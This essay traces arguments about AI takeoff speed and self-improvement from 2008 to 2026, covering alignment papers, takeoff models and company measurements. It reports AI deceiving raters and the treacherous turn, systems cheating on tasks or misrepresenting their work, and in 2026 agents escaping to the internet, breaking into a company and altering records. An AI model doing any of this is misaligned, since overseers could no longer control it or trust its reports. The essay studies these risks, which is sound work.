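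Field suggested that scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from real disagreement. Only 21% of respondents knew well or fairly well what was meant by "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with many different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

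### A paper translated into the language of deep learning

In 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, an essay for people familiar with machine learning. He wrote that it translated previous arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning. He then developed it into a paper of the same title with two academic co-authors. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explained that most earlier writing used abstract ideas, particularly from older kinds of AI, so it was unclear whether the arguments applied to systems trained with modern methods.

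"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" assumes that developers will first train a large network on data such as text and then improve it through human feedback. People rate the network's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. But people can reward only what looks good to them. In one experiment, a simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. A system that understood how people were training and checking it could choose to exploit raters' mistakes only when it expected nobody to notice.

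The next step concerns the goals a system learns. Researchers trained a program to open boxes with keys in a simple world where boxes outnumbered keys. When they tested it in a world with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had learned a goal that went along with reward in training but was not the one its designers intended. Ngo and colleagues expected more capable systems to learn goals that apply over longer periods and in unfamiliar situations, and thought some of these goals would be misaligned.

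Such a system would have a reason to behave well during training. High ratings make people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and they make training less likely to change its goals. The misaligned goal produces good behaviour, which earns reward, which strengthens the goal. Once good behaviour no longer serves that goal, the system can stop behaving well. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but here it results from an ordinary training process and doesn't require a jump in ability.

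They still included rapid change in the paper. They wrote that once AIs automate the work of building better AIs, progress will probably speed up significantly and could rapidly produce superhuman systems. They also warned that new abilities might emerge with little notice, using the language of emergence that Steinhardt's readers had liked. They described two ways AIs might gain power. In one, which they compared to Yudkowsky's early scenarios, a few systems quickly invent new weapons. In the other, people gradually lose control to millions of copies throughout the economy.

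Ngo published his stronger personal view in the forum essay, where any reader of the paper could find it, so the differences between the two texts give little reason to think he was hiding a belief. In the essay he said he expected superhuman AI soon after human-level AI. He noted that developers regularly make networks three times larger, the same step in size that separates chimpanzee brains from human ones. He also said he was most concerned about AIs gaining power through new technology. The paper gives more room to the views of researchers who fear a gradual loss of control, but it had three authors, and both texts say that progress could become very fast.

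Restating the argument for machine-learning researchers had limits, and the organizers of ICML rejected the paper in 2023. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum that mocks the community around Yudkowsky, quotes Ngo as saying that the organizers called the paper's key concerns too "speculative" and asked for more "objectively established technical work". The thread is a hostile, second-hand source, but a more sympathetic essay also reported the rejection and said that the chair had overruled reviewers who liked the paper.

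According to these accounts, the objection was to speculation in general. Self-improvement was a small part of the paper, and the main argument would work without it, but some readers still found the paper too speculative, apparently because Ngo and his co-authors kept the conclusion that AI could end human control of the world. Amodei and colleagues had avoided that complaint seven years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by asking readers to accept a smaller conclusion.

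Another major conference, ICLR, published the paper as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024). Its abstract refers to "hypothetical" AI systems and presents the problem as the technical difficulty of fine-tuning them to pursue goals aligned with human interests. The abstract of the version that the authors kept online opens with a blunter warning that such systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests. Later versions also contain new evidence, including a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. The change of wording, the new evidence, different reviewers or the arrival of ChatGPT could each have helped the paper get accepted, but the published record doesn't show which did.

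Ngo was accused in the forum thread of a rhetorical trick: repeating an old doctrine in the jargon of machine learning. He did change the vocabulary to reach a new audience, and said so at the start of his essay. But the change also let researchers test the argument in new ways. They can check whether a network exploits its raters' mistakes or recognizes that it is in training, whereas nobody in 2008 could have run an experiment on a machine that rewrote its own code to become superintelligent.

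## 2023 to 2026: rapid self-improvement returns to the argument

In Soares's 2022 argument, the dangerous step no longer required an AI to redesign itself. People on the other side of the debate, who expected continuous progress, then revived the idea of self-improvement. They asked how fast progress would become once AI systems did much of the work of AI research, and several concluded that superhuman AI might follow very useful AI within a few years, or even months.

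### A smooth curve that gets steep

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, released a draft of an early formal model of takeoff in January 2023 and the full report that June. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organizations could make the change profitably within a year. He chose 20% as the starting point because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

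Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If new algorithms need only a tenth of the computation to get the same result, each operation counts as ten old ones. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

so the growth rates of the three factors add up. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

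The rest of the model simulates how quickly developers cross that gap. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. This raises all three factors, so AI can take over still more tasks. The loop runs more slowly because each improvement takes more research than the one before and the tasks AI can't yet do hold up the others. Davidson reported the result at several stages of the calculation.

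| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate from human investment alone | 8 |
| Fuller model, still without help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI automating research | 5 |
| Median when all the inputs vary | 3 |

The feedback accounts for the drop from twelve years to five. The median is lower still, partly because a very large gap is impossible if powerful AI is fairly easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. After rough adjustments for what the model leaves out, Davidson's own median was also three years. He gave about a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected superintelligence within another year, since AI would by then have multiplied the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

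In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the draft, Davidson said he thought Christiano's 2018 essay had made a good case that takeoff would be continuous, but he wanted to draw attention to takeoffs that are continuous and still fast. He put the chance that takeoff would last less than a year, even without any sudden break in progress, at about 15%.

Davidson assumed, rather than showed, that progress would be continuous. In his model, ability improves smoothly with research effort, and some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. The model leaves out training data, the delay between developing a system and using it, and the possibility of a missing insight of the kind Bostrom described. It did provide a way to calculate the strength of the feedback. AI Impacts had said in 2018 that the case for fast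 growth through self-improvement could become strong if quantitative models of the feedback supported it. Davidson's model did, although many of its inputs were educated guesses.

### Takeoff in a year

"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, turned this kind of reasoning into a month-by-month story. A fictional American company uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 the systems speed up its algorithmic progress by about 50%, and the speedup keeps growing. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than the best humans, and by about the end of the year it has superintelligence. A Chinese rival stays close behind throughout. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

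The last stage of the story takes months, as in a hard takeoff, but it isn't abrupt. Each system is somewhat better than the one before it, and people inside the company watch the acceleration happen. They carry on largely because they fear losing the race. Christiano's gradual scenario had relied on similar competitive pressure, but spread over years of economic change.

Davidson had meanwhile moved to Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth considered a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates even if nobody builds more chips. A company can put a better algorithm to use almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large such an explosion would be. They gave about a 60% chance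 that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

These figures describe progress much faster than that of 2025, but much slower than the weekend takeover that Hanson had attributed to Yudkowsky. People could still observe ten years of progress happening in one year, though they might not have time to do much about it.

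### Byrnes's defence of the sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if researchers modelled it on the brain, defended a view much closer to the 2008 picture. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought large language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them would agree, if asked directly, that important changes in algorithms were possible, but they answered every other question about the future as if no such change would come.

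Byrnes did expect a hard takeoff. He thought that language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, and that they would not become superintelligent. The human brain learns differently, and he expected somebody to work out how. He thought most of the research would go into making a brain-like system useful at all, and that very little more would be needed to make it superintelligent. A small group might build such a system while the big companies were busy with language models.

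This argument adapts Bostrom's last key insight to a world with successful language models. Years of results from those models give Byrnes's view no support, but they also make it hard to refute, because he agrees that the models improve smoothly and denies that they are the relevant case. His 95% figure was an impression, not a survey result, but it suggests how thoroughly opinion in the field had changed since 2014.

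A critic quoted in the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1* accepted that a new paradigm might appear but asked why developers wouldn't combine it with language models. The critic argued that a brain-like system that also learned by imitating the best human work would be useful earlier, which would make the path to superintelligence smoother. Others in the discussion argued that the first versions of any new method would work badly, and that large companies would run them on enormous amounts of computing power well before anyone made them efficient enough to run in a basement.

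One researcher who replied gave about a 3% chance to the extreme version, in which a small team with a few dozen advanced chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He didn't think events had already falsified the idea, but he counted the AI investment boom as evidence of about two to one for slower takeoff, because the gradual view implied a great deal of earlier investment and the extreme version implied almost nothing about it. He gave a higher chance, about 10%, to a smaller jump, in which an advance worth at least two years of overall progress would arrive suddenly before AI could fully automate AI research.

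The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asked how new the new paradigm would have to be. It arranged AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, so the question is how far back its branch will split from that of today's chatbots. If the split is recent, much of the existing equipment and knowledge will carry over. But the tree doesn't show how large an effect the next branch will have. Byrnes could accept that his brain-like system will be a neural network and still expect it to go suddenly from below human ability to above it.

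### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", in September 2025. In a review, Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that their earlier case had depended heavily on the intelligence explosion, and that the book kept the conclusion but did little to defend that premise. She thought it was much less clear, without an explosion, why humanity would get only one attempt at aligning a powerful AI.

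Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument had never depended on an intelligence explosion. He argued that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. Nobody can safely test whether that system would try, because testing it would mean giving it the chance. Everything people learn about alignment before then comes from systems that could not have defeated humanity.

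Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove this first critical test. But it can make the test easier, because the last system too weak to win will then closely resemble the first that could. Engineers who have studied the weaker system will know a lot about the stronger one, unless behaviour changes sharply at that point. Soares's sharp left turn was meant to explain why it might. The book's argument therefore depends on the premise that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. An intelligence explosion is one reason to believe that premise, and without one the argument relies more heavily on the other reasons.

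The book also helps test the persuasion explanation. It was written for outsiders, and by Collier's account it played down the intelligence explosion, the premise that outsiders had always found strangest. This was hardly concealment, since Yudkowsky had been defending the idea in public for well over a decade. A short book for the general public also has to leave out any argument it can do without. Yet "AI 2027", which appeared five months earlier and also reached a wide audience, put self-improvement at the centre of its story. The two works expressed similar fears to similar readers in the same year but treated self-improvement in opposite ways, so the audience alone can't explain either approach.

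### AI at work on AI research

When these texts appeared, self-improvement was still mostly a forecast, but by 2026 companies were naming it as a goal. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists start-ups in the field, including Recursive, which describes itself as building "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

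The companies had also begun to publish measurements. Some of the most detailed appeared in "When AI builds itself", by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic (June 2026), and in another Anthropic post that September. The table draws on two summaries of these and other company reports: *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

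| Measure | Reported change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
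| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | More code need not mean more progress |
| How often Anthropic's models beat human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Single decisions are easier to judge than whole projects |
| OpenAI's research computing power used for AI coding | Up a hundredfold in six months | This measures use, not results |

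Every row comes from a company that benefits if its systems seem powerful. The trend is fairly clearly toward AI speeding up work, but estimates of how much are even less certain. A controlled study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers put their own gain at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues considered very likely an overestimate.

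Chan and colleagues also reported weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobeyed instructions, cheated on tasks or misrepresented what they had done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. In a demonstration, an automated system generated its own research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, but only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

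In the LessWrong discussion of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a commenter ran Davidson's model with settings chosen to match a story he had written almost two years earlier about the next five years. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Anthropic's 26% is close to that, but it is a share of one company's work, while the model's figure is a share of all AI research tasks. One good match from many possible settings is also only a weak test of the model.

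None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes greater use of AI in research from a sustained process in which each round of improvement increases the capacity for the next. That process could involve AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, without any single AI rewriting itself. Toby Ord also used "recursive self-improvement" broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases in which intelligence explodes, cases in which progress only speeds up by some factor, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

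### Would full automation cause an explosion?

The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 18 others wrote the September paper on an intelligence explosion. They reserved the term for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They thought such an acceleration was possible but uncertain and, like Forethought, focused on software.

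Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and the feedback begins when AI adds to that number. OpenAI could generate roughly 10¹³ tokens of text a day, and models working on research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a human working day. If future systems were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than those of 2026, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

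More researchers don't guarantee accelerating progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so the amount of research labour is proportional to *A*. In a model that economists often use for innovation, progress then follows

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + λ − β)

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio *r* = λ/β decides the outcome. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer, and progress fades.

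This is Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance in a form that people can try to measure. An earlier analysis of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so *r* was about 1.39 and each doubling took about 76% as long as the previous one. The table uses the same first doubling time as Chan and colleagues, 4.5 months, and adds two other values of *r* with β unchanged.

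| Doublings of software quality | Months if *r* = 1.39 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 34 |
| 9 | 17 | 40.5 | 98 |

In the first case, progress after about a year and a half is more than ten times as fast as it was at the beginning. In the last case, the same nine doublings take about eight years. The value 0.73 is the bottom of the plausible range for one of the three areas. The range for another went down to 0.38, and only in the third was the whole range above 1. The data therefore favour an explosion after full automation, but they leave a real chance that progress would fade.

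The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Some of what looks like better software may have been possible only because of better hardware, in which case the true *r* is lower. But most of the estimates ignore improvements to models after their initial training, and including those would raise *r*. The first case in the table reaches infinity after about 19 months, so it must stop holding before then. Growth is limited because some problems have to be solved in order and chips can run only so fast.

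Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loops of 2026 were already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiplied three quantities together, and a product greater than 1 would mean that the loops were strong enough.

- The return on research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both seemed to be roughly tripling every year, so they used a value of 1.
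- The response of capability to better algorithms was about 6.5, measured in points on an index of AI capability compiled by Epoch AI.
- The response of research effort to capability was the unknown.

The unknown has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make AI research at least 15% more productive. To see whether it did, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. Even if they accepted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers had reported, and assumed no gain in early 2025, each point added only about 9%, whereas reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the 16 points.

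By this calculation, AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. The fourfold figure was probably too high, so the real value was probably below 9%. But the calculation averages over more than a year in which the effect was growing, and Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out AI progress crossing the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues cited the work and agreed that progress had not reached the threshold, but thought newer systems were likely approaching it. The two papers are compatible because the estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research, while the 15% test applies to a time when people and AI systems still shared it.

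### Reasons to expect slower change

The record of AI capabilities doesn't clearly show how much research done by AI has contributed to progress. Chan and colleagues described the progress of the previous few years as rapid but largely steady, and an intelligence explosion as a departure from it. But they also cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which at first doubled about every seven months and since 2024 has doubled about every three months. That acceleration began before there was clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, so research done by AI is unlikely to have started it, though it may have contributed later. AI may also have offset the rising difficulty of research, in which case it contributed more than the trend shows. But the companies' figures may overstate its contribution, because they measured activity, such as lines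 of code, better than discovery.

Experiments may be the main bottleneck. A company with 20 million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. The limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, since researchers can sometimes predict from very small tests how a method will work at large scale. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a company has.

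An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues thought AI systems could become extremely good at improving scores on measurable tasks, such as programming and mathematics, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. They also mentioned local political opposition, which had led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

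Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more fundamentally in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to spread over decades because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They thought there would be no single moment when AI takes off, and that safety work should concentrate on making society resilient.

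Their evidence is mostly about how AI is used, while people who expect an intelligence explosion are mostly predicting what AI will be able to do. Davidson had already forecast the two separately. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but he thought companies would take about ten years to use aligned AI for nearly all of them. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't hold up AI research, because developers can use their own tools immediately. It would delay many of AI's wider effects, though, unless the systems ignored the limits people had set. In that case, Davidson thought, AI's impact could increase very suddenly when misaligned systems realized they could take power.

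### Old claims without the old jump

The argument of 2026 brought back the speed of the early case but not its abruptness. In the September paper, several large companies use AI throughout their research, and each generation of AI helps to build the next. The danger comes from how fast AI may improve, and it doesn't depend on a secret insight or a machine in a basement.

Some of the claims that Bostrom had based on a discontinuity returned in this form. Chan and colleagues warned that a state could turn a modest lead into something close to a decisive strategic advantage, because a few months matter much more when progress is fast. They also thought society would have less time to learn from mistakes, and that people who no longer did the research themselves might lose the skills to notice a problem. A misaligned system could then tamper with its successor. Rivalry between companies might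 make a decisive lead less likely, since publicly released models were only a few months behind the leading ones, but it would do little about the other dangers.

The treacherous turn came back in a somewhat different form. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests set up a shared message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They tried to alter the records of what they had done, but people found out. Barnett had predicted in 2019 that failed defections would come before successful ones, and this looks like an example, even if the agents weren't trying to take over anything larger than a test. It is not yet clear whether developers will learn enough from such failures, which is also part of his prediction.

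### Evidence or audience?

New evidence or a more receptive audience could explain why self-improvement returned to the argument, but neither explains the first stage of the return well. Davidson's draft appeared about two months after ChatGPT, but a participant in one online discussion noted that reports of this kind at Open Philanthropy usually took more than a year. Davidson must therefore have developed the basic argument before the public became interested in AI, and long before there was much AI research by AI to observe. He did depend on earlier results, since measuring progress in effective compute would have been hard to justify without the successes of scaling. But he was mainly adding mathematics to a dispute that Christiano and Yudkowsky had left unresolved, and he thanked Carl Shulman, a participant in their debates, for many of the core ideas.

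The work of early 2025 also came before the evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not conclusively above zero. "AI 2027" was an extrapolation. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had thought since about 2020 that takeoff would be faster than Christiano expected, so he at least did not need to change his mind. In this case, the argument's return seems to reflect who was writing and which part of their view they chose to develop.

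By 2026 evidence played a larger part in the argument. Chan and colleagues contrasted the situation with "even a year ago" and cited measurements that had not existed then to support their claim that an explosion might be near. Hinton had already said publicly in 2023 that recent language models had made him expect human-level AI much sooner than he used to, but he had changed his mind about timing, not about an explosion. Chan and colleagues don't say which of them had previously doubted the feedback argument, so it is unclear from their paper how many of them the new measurements persuaded.

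The audience had changed too. The paper was written for policymakers and called for preparation "at the highest levels of government leadership" for an intelligence explosion, which would have been an odd request in 2015. Claims of rapid self-improvement, which had once embarrassed researchers, could now help companies attract investors. That is a reason to distrust the companies' figures, but it doesn't explain why economists with no product to sell were calculating the same feedback, which they found too weak so far.

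The main difference between the 2026 argument and the 2008 one is that some supporters of the 2026 argument have said what evidence would weaken it. The case for an explosion in software alone becomes weaker if new models keep adding less than 15% to research productivity for each point of capability, or if better data push *r* below 1. Companies hold most of the data needed to test this, including how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, but they have published little of it.
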